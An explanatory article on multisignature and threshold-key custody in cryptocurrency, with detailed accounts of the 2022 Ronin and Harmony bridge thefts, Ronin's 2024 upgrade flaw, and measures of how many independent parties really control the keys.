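# Multisignature bridge hacks and permanently frozen funds in cryptocurrency custody

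## How shared keys protect cryptocurrency, and what they promise

Multisignature custody secures cryptocurrency with several keys, so that a set number of key holders must approve any transfer. Companies, investment funds and the services that carry assets between blockchains use it, or the closely related threshold cryptography, to guard holdings worth billions of dollars. The arrangement can fail in two ways. A thief who collects enough approvals can steal the funds, as happened at the Ronin and Harmony bridges in 2022. Owners who cannot collect enough approvals lose the use of their own money, and in 2017 a fault in a program from the company Parity froze the funds of owners who still had all their keys. Some writers on AI governance now propose a similar arrangement for the files that make up an advanced AI model, with governments as the key holders.

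### Private keys and signatures

A blockchain is a public record of who owns what, and thousands of computers keep identical copies of it. The record contains no names. Each balance belongs to an address, and each address has a private key, which is a secret number up to 78 digits long on Bitcoin and Ethereum that the owner's software picks at random. From the private key, the software computes a public key, which anybody may know. This takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to work out the private key from the public key.

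To spend, the owner's software combines the private key with the text of the transaction ("move 10 ether from this address to that one") to produce a number called a signature. Any computer on the network can use the public key to confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the transaction since. The owner's authority rests entirely on passing this check, so a thief with a copy of the private key can also spend the funds, and if the owner loses the key, nobody can issue a replacement. This is the reasoning behind the slogan "not your keys, not your coins". *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an April 2026 briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, quotes the slogan mainly to qualify it, since the administrators of some newer networks can move funds without the owner's key.

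Shared keys protect funds only if signatures cannot be forged, though forgery did not cause the failures at Ronin, Harmony and Parity. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but did not name any algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the elliptic-curve signatures used by Bitcoin and Ethereum are affected.

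### Five of nine

Protecting a single key from theft can make it easier to lose, a problem described before cryptocurrency existed. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) observed that keeping the key in one well-guarded place is the best defence against theft, but then a computer failure or a sudden death makes everything behind it inaccessible. Making copies solves that problem but makes the key easier to steal.

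Multisignature custody uses an m-of-n rule, under which any m of the n key holders can act together and fewer cannot. In a 5-of-9 arrangement, nine people or machines each hold a key, and any five of them can move the funds, but four cannot. All 126 possible groups of five have the same authority.

An m-of-n rule protects against both theft and loss. A thief with fewer than m keys cannot move any money, and the owners can lose up to n minus m keys and still move it themselves. In a 5-of-9 wallet, four stolen keys are useless to a thief, and the owners can lose four keys and carry on with the other five. If a fifth key is lost, nobody can move anything. The smallest number of lost keys that freezes a wallet, n minus m plus 1, is the blocking number. It is also the minimum number of holders who can stop a transaction by refusing to sign.

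| Rule | Stolen keys that give a thief nothing | Lost keys that do no harm | Blocking number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-of-9 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 3-of-9 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6-of-9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 8-of-9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 9-of-9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle columns always add up to eight. With nine holders, a rule that withstands one more theft withstands one fewer loss, and the only way to improve on both is to add holders. Shamir singled out the case where n equals 2m minus 1, which is 5-of-9 for nine holders, as "very robust". If a disaster destroys four of the nine keys and a thief then steals copies of four of the remaining five, the owners still have enough keys and the thief does not.

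Designers sometimes choose the number of required keys for reasons other than preventing theft. Sky Mavis, the company behind the Ronin network, chose five of nine because some of the computers holding the keys kept falling behind, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), published after the theft. Shamir, who was as concerned with politics as with crime, thought threshold rules ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. Requiring everyone's consent would give each member a veto and could paralyse the group. A well-chosen m lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block a decision.

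### Separate keys, or one key in shares

There are two ways to enforce a 5-of-9 rule, and they break in different places.

In a multisignature arrangement, or multisig, each of the nine holders has a complete private key of their own, and a program counts the valid signatures. On Ethereum this program is a smart contract, which is stored on the blockchain and holds and moves funds by fixed rules. Every computer on the network runs it and must reach the same result, so even its author can't make it break the rules, though the rules themselves may allow changes. A 5-of-9 contract stores the nine holders' addresses and the number five. When a payment request arrives, the contract counts each attached signature that is valid and comes from a listed address it hasn't already counted. It pays once it has counted five. Multisigs can also control powers other than spending. Travers Smith describe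 a 9-of-12 multisig through which the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, can rewrite parts of that network's code.

In threshold cryptography, a single private key exists only as shares. Shamir's method of making them uses little more than school algebra. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and m points fix a curve whose equation has m minus 1 as its highest power. Suppose someone wants to split the secret 7 so that any two of three holders can recover it. They draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at height 7 and has a random slope, say 3. The shares are the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can redraw the line and read off the 7. A holder with only the 10 knows one point, and a line through that point can cross the axis anywhere. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number,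 as hours do on a clock, so every possible secret remains equally likely to that holder. A 5-of-9 split works the same way, using nine points on a fourth-degree curve. Four shares reveal nothing about the key, however fast the computer or clever the mathematics, because they lack the information needed to determine it.

Shamir's scheme was vulnerable when the key was used. He imagined a company's cheque-signing machine that read three executives' cards, rebuilt the key, signed, and destroyed its copy. Anyone who controls such a machine while it holds the rebuilt key has the whole key. Threshold signing never rebuilds the key. Instead, each holder's computer uses its own share to produce a partial result for the transaction, and enough partial results combine into one ordinary signature. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) define the field by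 this ability of several parties to jointly carry out a cryptographic algorithm without bringing the key together in any single place. The document, from the US standards agency NIST, invites cryptographers to submit designs for public analysis, so official guidance on which schemes to trust is still some way off.

A multisig leaves a public record of which five keys approved a payment, while a threshold signature usually looks like the signature of one person. Replacing a holder in a multisig means changing the list in the contract. With shares, the holders can draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out new points. Shamir noted that doing this frequently stops a thief from slowly collecting shares over the years, because old shares do not combine with new ones. Multisig users depend on the contract that counts approvals, while threshold signature users depend on the software that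 each holder runs.

Threshold cryptography can also keep data secret. A multisig contract can withhold money, but it cannot hide data because anyone can read its contents. In threshold decryption, the holders use their shares to decrypt data, again without assembling the key.

Threshold decryption makes the comparison with AI possible. An AI model's weights are the numbers that encode what it learned in training (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026), and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Weight escrow means keeping a usable, encrypted copy of those weights under keys that the developer does not control alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note and self-described work in progress, proposes that nine founding countries, led by the United States, each hold a part of the encrypted weights, and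 that decryption require the agreement of two-thirds of them (6 of 9). The stated purpose is to guard against the United States taking over the project for itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, discusses "shared model governance", in which a model runs only if all the parties agree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body issues the decryption keys. Governments outside the United States have reason to be interested. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the US administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models in July 2026, and that its Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

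### Into a bridge and out again

Most of the evidence on how shared keys fail under attack comes from bridges, which are services that lock assets on one blockchain and issue matching claims on another. People need bridges because a coin cannot leave its own chain. Ether, for example, exists only as an entry in Ethereum's record. Early designs let two traders swap coins across chains without a custodian, but according to the survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), thin markets and slow settlement pushed users towards bridges.

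Suppose a player wants to spend 10 ether in Axie Infinity, a game that runs on the Ronin blockchain. She sends the ether to the bridge's smart contract on Ethereum, which locks it and logs the deposit. Nine validators, which are computers that approve a network's or bridge's transactions, monitor the bridge for deposits. Each has its own key and can sign a confirmation that the deposit took place. Once five have signed, the Ronin side of the bridge credits her with claims that she can later redeem for the 10 locked ether.

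To return to Ethereum, she hands in the claims on Ronin. The validators check this and sign to confirm that she may withdraw 10 ether. According to *DeFi targeted by State Sponsored Adversaries* (2022), by the blockchain-monitoring service Forta, the signed approval then goes to the withdrawal function of the contract on Ethereum, which validates it and pays out to her wallet. The 10 ether come from the common pool of everyone's deposits.

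The contract on Ethereum has no access to Ronin's records, so it cannot check whether she handed in any claims or ever had any. It checks only the signatures, and five valid signatures on an invented withdrawal produce the same payment as five on a real one. The thousands of computers running Ethereum guarantee only that the contract follows its rules, and under those rules anyone with five keys can approve a withdrawal. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* makes this criticism of bridges in general, arguing that users who think they are relying on a blockchain's consensus may in fact be relying on its administrators.

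Bridges attract thieves because they pool many users' money behind a few keys. Robbing a million players individually would take a million stolen keys, but five were enough to rob the Ronin bridge, which held nearly $3.6 billion before the theft, by Forta's figures. *SoK* (2023), a systematic study of bridge security, counted around 80 bridges and dated the first reported attack to July 2021, when ChainSwap lost $8 million. A theft also threatens people who hold claims on the far chain, because those claims have value only while the locked assets exist. When a thief empties the pool, holders have reason to rush for whatever is left, as depositors do at a failing bank.

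Some bridges do not share control at all. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (2025), which compares how bridges lock, confirm and release assets, lists one run by the exchange Binance, which holds the assets in its own wallet and also operates the system that detects deposits. Having nine validators looks like a clear improvement, but how much it helps depends on who runs them and what machines they run on.

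### What the promises take for granted

Shared keys protect against theft and loss only if the program that counts the signatures works. If the contract accepts a forged signature, or counts one signature five times, a thief may need one key or none. If the contract stops running, the owners can't move their funds even with all nine keys, which is roughly what happened to Parity's users.

They also assume that keys fail independently. If each of nine keys has a 10% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that five or more are stolen is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. A 5-of-9 rule then makes theft far less likely than it would be with a single key. But if four of the nine keys are on the same company's servers, and a break-in there also has a 10% chance, a thief who gets in needs only one of the other five keys. The overall chance of theft rises to about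 4%, or one in 24. If all nine holders run the same software, and a flaw with a 10% chance of being exploited exposes every key, the overall chance is 10%, the same as for a single key. The figures for losing keys are identical under a 5-of-9 rule, because the owners are also locked out once five keys are missing.

The rule is "5-of-9" in all three cases. A smart contract stores nine addresses, which don't show whether nine organisations control them or only two. *SoK* (2025), a review of bridge hacks, draws the same lesson from Harmony's bridge, where two of five keys were enough: the system worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that nobody with two keys would be malicious.

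## The Ronin and Harmony thefts of 2022

On 23 March 2022, the Ronin bridge's contract on Ethereum received two withdrawal requests, one for 173,600 ether and one for 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar. Each request carried valid signatures from five of the nine validators, so the contract paid, although no player had submitted matching claims on the Ronin side. The U.S. Treasury called the theft the largest virtual currency heist to date. Three months later, a thief took about $100 million from Horizon, a bridge run by the company Harmony that required only two signatures.

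Both thieves got genuine signing power from the companies that ran the bridges, so neither needed to exploit a mistake in the contract.

### Five signatures from one company's systems

Almost everything known about the Ronin break-in comes from Sky Mavis, which published an alert on 29 March and a longer account some weeks later. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's staff were under constant spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular target), and one employee, who no longer works there, fell for it. The company gave no other details about how the attackers got in.

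In July 2022 the news site The Block reported, citing two anonymous sources, that a fake job offer had led to the Ronin hack. According to the sources, people claiming to represent a company that did not exist contacted Sky Mavis staff, partly through LinkedIn, and encouraged them to apply for jobs. After several rounds of interviews, one engineer received an extremely generous offer as a PDF. Downloading the file let spyware into Ronin's systems. This is consistent with Sky Mavis's own reports, which mentioned phishing but not a job offer.

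The thief used the employee's access to get into Sky Mavis's internal systems and take over the four validators the company ran. That left the thief one signature short. Sky Mavis had relied on this margin, and wrote afterwards that four of nine validators "would not be enough to forge withdrawals".

The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, whose members vote on how to use a shared treasury. Ronin's users normally pay a small fee, called gas, for each transaction, but Sky Mavis also ran a server, called a gas-free node, that accepted transactions without the fee. In November 2021 the node could not handle the number of players, so Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help distribute the free transactions. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended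 in December 2021, but nobody removed the allowlist entry. In March 2022 the thief, already inside Sky Mavis's systems, used the gas-free node to obtain the DAO validator's signature on the two withdrawals.

Sky Mavis was inconsistent about whether the thief ever held Axie DAO's key. It counted five hacked private keys, but the method it described produces a signature without giving the thief the key. The contract on Ethereum checks only signatures, so the theft would have worked either way. The difference mattered for the repair, because giving the DAO's validator a new key would have achieved nothing while the old permission remained in place.

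The permission probably also let Sky Mavis empty the bridge from November 2021 onwards, though presumably neither side intended this. Sky Mavis had four validators and a way to obtain a fifth signature, so the company, or anyone who broke into it, had all the approvals that the 5-of-9 rule required.

The company's diagnosis changed during the first week. Updates to Ronin's alert said on 30 March that all the evidence pointed to social engineering rather than a technical flaw, and on 31 March that the root cause was the small number of validators. Neither seems a full explanation. Phishing got the thief four signatures, which would not have been enough to drain the pool without the forgotten permission. A set of 18 validators with a threshold of ten would have been no safer if Sky Mavis had run eight of them and could call on two more.

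### Six days

Ethereum's public record showed both withdrawals as soon as they went through. Sky Mavis did not notice, because it had no proper system for tracking large outflows from the bridge. The company found out on 29 March, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

Aleksander Leonard Larsen, Sky Mavis's chief operating officer, told Fortune (2022) that the theft had taken all the bridge's ether and USDC, so the matching claims on Ronin were "not currently backed by anything". He compared the bridge to the network's bank. The theft did not affect tokens native to the game, such as AXS and SLP. Sky Mavis closed the bridge and the network's token exchange, Katana. The trading platform Binance cut its own connection to Ronin.

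The bridge stayed open for six days after the theft, while players held claims on an empty pool. As far as anyone has shown, the thief could have used the same five signatures again during that time. Finding the theft on the first day would not have reversed it, since the money left in two transactions, and most of it was still in the thief's wallet on 29 March.

### Why the dollar totals differ

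Published figures for the Ronin loss range from $540 million to $622 million, although sources agree on the quantities of cryptocurrency stolen. The Record's *US agency attributes $540 million Ronin hack to North Korean APT group* (2022) gives the lower figure. Locke's *Hackers just stole more than a half billion dollars* (2022) gave the higher one on the day Sky Mavis disclosed the theft. The FBI put the loss at $620 million.

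Most of the gap comes from ether's price, which rose during the six days before anyone noticed the theft. A total based on the 23 March price is therefore lower than one based on the 29 March price. After subtracting the $25.5 million in USDC, the lower total implies about $2,960 per ether and the higher about $3,440. Some accounts, including one of Ronin's own later notices, add to the confusion by dating the theft itself to 29 March.

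### The thief, and the money that came back

On 14 April 2022 the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group and APT38, which it described as cyber actors associated with North Korea (UPI, 2022). The same day the US Treasury added the Ethereum address that had received the money to its sanctions list, with Lazarus as the owner. Neither agency published the technical evidence behind the attribution, but no rival account has gained support.

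The thieves then used mixers, services that pool coins from many users to hide where each came from. Treasury traced over $20.5 million of the proceeds to Blender.io, which in May 2022 became the first mixer it had ever sanctioned. A second mixer, Tornado Cash, handled over $455 million, nearly three-quarters of the loss, according to the U.S. Treasury (2022), which sanctioned it in August.

Investigators recovered a small part of the money stolen from Ronin. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis helped the US government recover about $30 million, according to CoinDesk's *Ronin Bridge*. In Norway, the economic crime authority Økokrim worked with FBI specialists to track the laundering around the clock and made one of the largest seizures of money in the country's history. It handed over the proceeds in 2024. The Block's *Norwegian government freezes and returns $5.7 million connected to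 Ronin hack* (2024) gives the amount in dollars, while Digi.no's *Økokrim* reports that 60 million kroner went to Ronin because the company had covered the players' losses.

A further $40 million or so was still frozen in June 2024 with no date for its return, according to DL News' *Norway returns almost $6m in funds stolen from ‘Axie Infinity’*. It isn't clear whether this includes the $30 million. If not, the recovered and frozen funds total about $76 million, or 12% of the loss at the FBI's valuation. Sky Mavis said that about 15% of the recovered assets would go to forensic firms, lawyers and accountants, and the rest to the Axie Infinity treasury.

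### How users got their money

Sky Mavis repaid the players long before any of this because it raised new money. On 6 April 2022 it announced $150 million from investors led by Binance, which it would combine with funds from its own and Axie Infinity's balance sheets. The bridge stayed shut while engineers rebuilt it and auditors reviewed the work. Sky Mavis first hoped to reopen it by the end of April, then in mid or late May, then in mid-June. It reopened on 28 June, 13 weeks after the theft was discovered.

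Ronin's reopening notice accounts for the missing ether as follows.

| Part of the 173,600 ether | Amount | Who replaced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that users moved out through Binance from 2 April | 46,000 | Axie Infinity's balance sheet and the founding team |
| Other users' claims | 71,600 | Sky Mavis |
| Axie DAO's treasury | 56,000 | Nobody |

Sky Mavis also replaced the USDC and wrote that all users "have been made whole". This was true for the players, but nearly a third of the stolen ether belonged to Axie DAO, whose allowlist the thief had used. Sky Mavis left that part uncovered while it worked with law enforcement, and it was the largest loss that nobody reimbursed. If the money was not recovered within two years, the DAO was to vote on what to do.

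The fall in cryptocurrency prices reduced the cost of Sky Mavis's promise to repay users. An ether was worth about $3,400 at the end of March and roughly $1,150 by late June, judging by the value that reporters put on the Harmony thief's wallets. The 71,600 ether that Sky Mavis had to replace would have cost about $245 million at the March price and about $82 million at the June price. The actual cost depends on when the company bought the ether, which it did not disclose. A bridge that repays users in the asset they deposited bears the risk that the asset's price will rise before it buys the replacement.

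### The rebuilt bridge

Sky Mavis first responded by raising the threshold from five signatures to eight, which would have left the March attackers three signatures short. The company had chosen five because some validators were slow, and under the new rule any two of them could stop the bridge. Sky Mavis evidently accepted that risk in an emergency.

It also replaced all its own validators on 31 March and began to recruit others. By the time of the longer account, the number of validators had risen from nine to 11, and three more were about to join. The target was 21 within three months and eventually more than 100.

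The new bridge, which opened in June, required more approval for larger withdrawals. Those under $1 million needed signatures from 70% of the validators, or eight of the 11. Withdrawals of $1 million or more needed 90%, or ten signatures, and those of $10 million or more also needed a human review, which could take seven days. The validators could also limit the daily total, initially to $50 million, but the largest withdrawals were exempt because people already reviewed them.

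These limits are arguably a more important repair than the extra signatures. A thief who had every validator's signature but could not get past the human review could have taken $50 million a day. Six undetected days would have cost about $300 million, half of what the bridge lost in March. But an administrator could reset the limit once a busy day had used it up, so the protection also depended on who had that power and how well they guarded it.

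A group of "governors" would now vote on changes to the bridge itself: adding or removing validators, altering thresholds and upgrading contracts. Sky Mavis compared a governor's key to a cold wallet, which its owner keeps offline, and a validator's key to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet and signs routinely. The company had already called Ronin "the gold standard when it comes to security" in its April account.

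### The upgrade of August 2024

Two years later, the bridge stopped enforcing its approval threshold altogether. On 6 August 2024, Ronin upgraded the bridge, which then held more than $850 million. At about 9:37 UTC, somebody withdrew 3,996 ether, worth $9.8 million, without the required approvals. Nearly $2 million in USDC followed at 10:11. Ronin paused the bridge at 10:15, according to the timeline in The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024).

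The contract gave each bridge operator a voting weight, and it paid a withdrawal once the attached signatures carried enough weight. The normal requirement was 70% of the operators, according to *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge* by the security auditors Three Sigma. The contract calculated the required weight from the operators' total weight. The upgrade took the software from version 2 to version 4 in one step, and according to Rekt's *Ronin Network*, the team ran the set-up function for version 4 but skipped the one for version 3. The total weight therefore stayed at its default value of zero. Since 70% of zero is zero, the contract accepted any signature.

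The withdrawals went to MEV bots, automated programs that scan a blockchain for profitable transactions. The bots' operators acted as white hats, hackers who report a flaw instead of exploiting it, and returned all of the ether and USDC within the day. Ronin paid them a bounty of $500,000.

The bridge was clearly better protected than in 2022 in one respect, because its contract capped how much a single transaction could withdraw. Both withdrawals reached that cap, which Ronin credited with preventing further damage. Together they took about 1.4% of what the bridge held, whereas the 2022 thief took all its ether and USDC. Ronin also closed the bridge within 40 minutes, after a warning from the white hats. As in 2022, the company learned of the problem from outsiders.

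The cap provided only part of the protection. It limited the size of each withdrawal but not the number, and a hostile attacker would have had 38 minutes to repeat them. The daily limit would then have been the main constraint on the total loss. If that limit was still $50 million, as in 2022, and the faulty upgrade had left it intact, the attacker could have taken at most about 6% of the pool.

The 2022 reforms did nothing to catch the mistake. The upgrade went through Ronin's governance process, which was meant to involve more people in such decisions, but those who approved it either did not check for the missing step or could not see it. More validators would not have helped either, because the rule to which Ronin had been adding independent signatures for two years did not count them for part of one morning.

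Ronin reopened the bridge after audits by two outside firms, as Coinspeaker's *Ronin Network Reopens Bridge after $10M Exploit in August* reports. After comparing three outside providers, it then replaced its own bridge with a system from the company Chainlink, citing among other things an independent risk-management network, limits on the rate of withdrawals and a compulsory delay before upgrades take effect, according to CryptoSlate. Such a delay gives people time to inspect a faulty upgrade before it can do harm. The Defiant's *Ronin Network Migrates $450M Legacy Bridge Across 12 Assets to Chainlink CCIP* puts the assets moved at over $450 million. By April 2025 Ronin had shut down the old bridge, except for a page where users could complete their remaining withdrawals.

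### Harmony's two signatures

In June 2022, five days before Ronin reopened, thieves emptied the Ethereum side of Horizon, a bridge belonging to the Californian company Harmony. Horizon connected Harmony's own blockchain to Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain. Any two key holders of its multisig could release the locked assets.

Sources disagree about how many key holders there were. The security firm Halborn describes five, as does Rekt's *Harmony Bridge*, which also lists the two addresses that the thief used. Kharif and Shukla (2022) reported in *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge* that Xuxian Jiang, head of PeckShield, a security firm Harmony had contacted for help, spoke of four. Harmony may have added a key, or somebody may have miscounted. The thief needed two keys in either case.

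Under a 2-of-5 rule, owners can lose three keys and still move their funds, but the rule gives little protection against theft. If each key has an independent 10% chance of being stolen in a year, as in the earlier example, a thief has about an 8% chance of getting at least two of the five, only slightly lower than the 10% chance with a single key. With two of four, the chance is about 5%, so if Harmony did add a fifth key without raising the threshold, it made theft easier.

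In April 2022, only days or weeks after the Ronin theft, Ape Dev, founder of the investment firm Chainstride Capital, warned on Twitter that the security of Horizon, which then held $330 million, depended entirely on two of four signers. If a thief compromised two of them, Ape Dev wrote, "we're going to see another 9 figure hack" (quoted in Haig, *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges*). Harmony did not change the two-signer requirement.

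The theft began on 23 June at 11:06 UTC. According to CertiK's *Harmony Incident Analysis*, the first transfer began when an account on the contract's list of owners submitted a transaction to release 13,100 ether. An owner's account then confirmed it, which gave the contract the approvals it required, and the contract instructed a second contract, which held the ether, to send it to the thief. The thief repeated the procedure for other assets. CertiK counted twelve transactions, ranging from $49,178 to more than $41 million, for a total of about $97 million.

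Harmony announced the theft over 14 hours after the money started to move, by Rekt's count. It stopped the bridge and asked exchanges to watch for the stolen assets. Blockworks' *Harmony’s Cross-Chain Horizon Bridge Hacked for $100M* reports that Harmony also contacted the authorities. The theft did not affect a separate bridge for bitcoin, which stored its assets differently. Harmony offered the thief a bounty for returning the money, which a critic quoted by ForkLog called "clownish". It later raised the signature threshold to four of five.

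Horizon's users did much worse than Ronin's. The theft affected tokens held in about 64,000 wallets. CoinClear, an anonymous review site and not a strong source, reports that Harmony's plan to compensate users with newly created tokens was rejected and that the bridged assets lost their backing.

### Where the keys were

Three days after the theft, Harmony's chief executive, Stephen Tse, said that its investigators had found no fault in the contracts but had found evidence of compromised private keys. He said Harmony had stored the keys itself and encrypted each one twice, with a passphrase and with a key management service. Security Affairs quotes the claim that "no single machine had access to multiple plaintext keys". The attacker had still reached and decrypted some of them.

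Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, had already reported speculation that the two addresses were hot wallets whose private keys were stored on servers in plaintext, so a thief who got into those servers could have read the keys without breaking any encryption. Rekt called the method of attack unknown.

The two versions conflict less than they appear to. A server that approves withdrawals automatically has to use its key many times a day, and such software usually decrypts the key and holds it in memory to do so. Encryption then protects the stored copy from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone who controls the running machine. Harmony denied only that any one machine could read several keys. Several machines could still have held one readable key each, and under Harmony's rule a thief had to break into only two of them. Ducklin noted in *Harmony blockchain loses nearly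 $100M due to hacked private keys* that the thieves needed at least two keys, each stored in two parts, and still got them.

Harmony later published a fuller account of the attack. In July 2026 the security writer Rick Howard sorted its claims by how well outsiders could confirm them. According to Howard's *Kill Chain* (2026), Harmony's server logs showed the attackers studying the bridge from 2 June. On 17 June they tricked at least one developer into installing malicious software on a laptop. The next day they exploited a flaw in a software package, which Harmony believed gave them the addresses of all the servers in its private cloud. They also gained hidden access to "one or more servers".

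Howard found independent confirmation only for the fraudulent withdrawals and the laundering. Harmony's own account is the only source for the phishing, the software flaw and the access to the servers. Harmony did not identify the malicious software, and much of its description of the attackers' methods is what it thought likely. It also did not establish how the attackers decrypted the keys. If they entered only one server, and no single machine could read more than one key, it is hard to see how they obtained two. Presumably they entered several servers, or found the passphrases and broke the encryption elsewhere, but the published evidence does not show which.

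### Tracing Harmony's thief

Within a week of the Harmony theft, the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic had linked it to the Lazarus Group, according to Ligon (2022) in *North Korean hackers were behind the $100 million Harmony crypto heist*. Elliptic based this on where the money went and how the thieves laundered it. They had swapped the stolen tokens for 85,837 ether, according to Howard, and sent it in batches to the mixer Tornado Cash. Treasury put the amount that went through Tornado Cash at more than $96 million, nearly all of what was stolen.

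The FBI made the first official attribution of the Harmony theft in January 2023, seven months after it happened. Earlier that month, the thieves had moved about $60 million in ether through Railgun, a privacy service, and on to three exchanges. Elliptic estimated that about 70% of all money ever sent through Railgun came from the Harmony theft, so there was little other money to disguise it. The exchanges Binance and Huobi blocked part of the $60 million, according to The Record's *FBI* (2023).

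The Record also states that, according to the FBI, the thieves used malware called TraderTraitor, which Lazarus usually spreads through fake job advertisements. Howard treats TraderTraitor as the US government's name for a whole North Korean campaign against cryptocurrency firms, and notes that no agency has published technical details that tie a particular tool to Harmony. He sees a consensus that North Korea was behind the theft, but much less certainty about which group carried it out. The similarity to Ronin, which Harmony stressed, is weak evidence of which group was responsible, because a great many attacks begin with phishing an employee.

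### A weakness in the open and one out of sight

Harmony's threshold was public. Ape Dev found it without access to the company and correctly predicted the method of the theft and the rough size of the loss. Nobody had verified the contract's code on Etherscan, the main public site for examining Ethereum contracts, so Ape Dev had to rely on a version posted elsewhere. Depositors could have looked up the same rule and withdrawn their money, but an attacker could also have learned from it that two keys were enough to take the funds.

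Outsiders could not tell from the contract that Harmony stored the keys itself. The company disclosed this only after the theft, while defending its encryption. So even in Harmony's case, the public record had shown how few signatures a thief needed, but not whether the keys were stored together.

Ronin's contract required signatures from five of nine validators, which looked respectable. An auditor could have checked every line of it without finding the flaw, which was an allowlist entry left over from a busy month and kept on servers the public could not see. Someone who knew that Sky Mavis ran four of the validators would have had reason to think the safety margin was thin, but would not have known that the entry already gave Sky Mavis access to a fifth signature. Only Sky Mavis and Axie DAO were in a position to know that, and each could reasonably have assumed that the other had removed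 the entry.

Deleting the allowlist entry would have left the Ronin thief with four signatures on 23 March, one too few. Requiring more than five signatures would also have stopped the theft. Either remedy would have worked at least until the thief found another way to get more signatures. For Harmony, the obvious remedy was to require four signatures out of five, as the company did afterwards. Whether that would have stopped the same attack depends on how many keys the thief had decrypted. Harmony said "a number of these keys" and has never given the number.

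## Counting the independent parties behind the keys

A bridge's contract fixes how many signatures a thief must produce, but the thief may need far fewer break-ins to get them. Ronin's contract required five signatures, and one company's systems supplied all five. The effective threshold is the smallest number of independent points of control that an attacker must capture to obtain m approvals.

### Finding the smallest set

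A point of control is any person, organisation, account or machine that an attacker could take over to sign with at least one key. Examples include the key's owner, the administrator of the server that stores the key, the firm that hosts the server, a supplier whose updates run on it, and anyone the owner has allowed to request signatures. Anyone who can rewrite the list of key holders is also a point of control, and an attacker who takes over that person can get every approval at once by adding accomplices to the list.

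To find the effective threshold, list the points of control, write down which keys each one yields, and look for the smallest group that yields m different keys. If point p yields the set of keys K(p), the effective threshold is the size of the smallest set Q of points for which

|⋃ K(p), over all p in Q| ≥ m

If an attacker who captures an administrator's account can also get into the hosting account, the two count as one point.

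*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) uses a similar model to replay past bridge hacks. It gives each key a single owner and checks whether the owners an attacker has compromised hold enough keys. This is simpler, but it leaves out keys that the owner and the host can each use. The paper's checklist for live bridges partly fills this gap by including checks for whether key holders share an organisation, a hosting account, a data provider or software.

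At Ronin, the attacker who breached Sky Mavis's systems obtained the company's four keys and, through the forgotten allowlist entry, Axie DAO's signature. The nominal threshold was five signatures, but the attacker had to compromise only one party. Published accounts differ on how many validators the company controlled. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* gives four, while *SoK*, a 2024 review of flaws in bridge design, gives five because it includes Axie DAO's validator.

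Deleting the allowlist entry would have raised the effective threshold to two. Raising the nominal threshold to eight, as Sky Mavis did after the theft, would have raised the effective threshold to four (Sky Mavis and three others), even with the entry still in place. Both figures assume that the remaining validators were independent of Sky Mavis and of each other, but nobody has published evidence that they were.

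Harmony's nominal threshold was two, but its effective threshold depends on which account of the key storage is right. Harmony, which held all the keys, said that no machine could read more than one. Digital Money Box's *Harmony’s $100M Hack Was Due to a Compromised Multi-Sig Scheme, Says Analyst* reports a rival account from Mudit Gupta, then security chief at the blockchain company Polygon. He said the keys were in plaintext on the "server(s)" that processed withdrawals, which leaves open whether they were all on one machine.

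| How Harmony's keys were kept | Servers to capture | Organisations to capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate organisations each held one | 2 | 2 |
| Harmony held them all, one readable key per server | 2 | 1 |
| Harmony held them all, in plaintext on separate servers | 2 | 1 |
| Harmony held them all, with two in plaintext on one server | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows what a depositor might have assumed from the contract, but neither account supports it. In the middle rows, the effective threshold is two only if breaking into one server did not help the thief break into the next. Harmony has not shown this, and its own account, in which the attack began with a phished developer, suggests that one intrusion into the company was enough.

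### Comparison with the Nakamoto coefficient

The Nakamoto coefficient, which Srinivasan and Lee introduced in 2017, is a similar measure for whole blockchains. It is the smallest number of entities that together make 51% of the contributions to a system. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) calculates it by adding up the entities' shares, from the largest down, until the total reaches 0.51. If the target is m keys instead of 51%, the result equals the effective threshold whenever each key has exactly one point of control.

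Keys can usually be grouped in several ways. Assmann and Burri (2024), in *Advancing Blockchain Scalability*, calculate a separate coefficient for owners, data centres, countries and so on. In their example, a network has seven computers: two each in the United States, Switzerland and Germany, and one in Britain. Any three computers can stall it. No country has three, but any two countries together have at least three, so the coefficient for countries is two. According to *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023), Srinivasan judges a system by its least decentralised part, so he uses the lowest of the separate coefficients.

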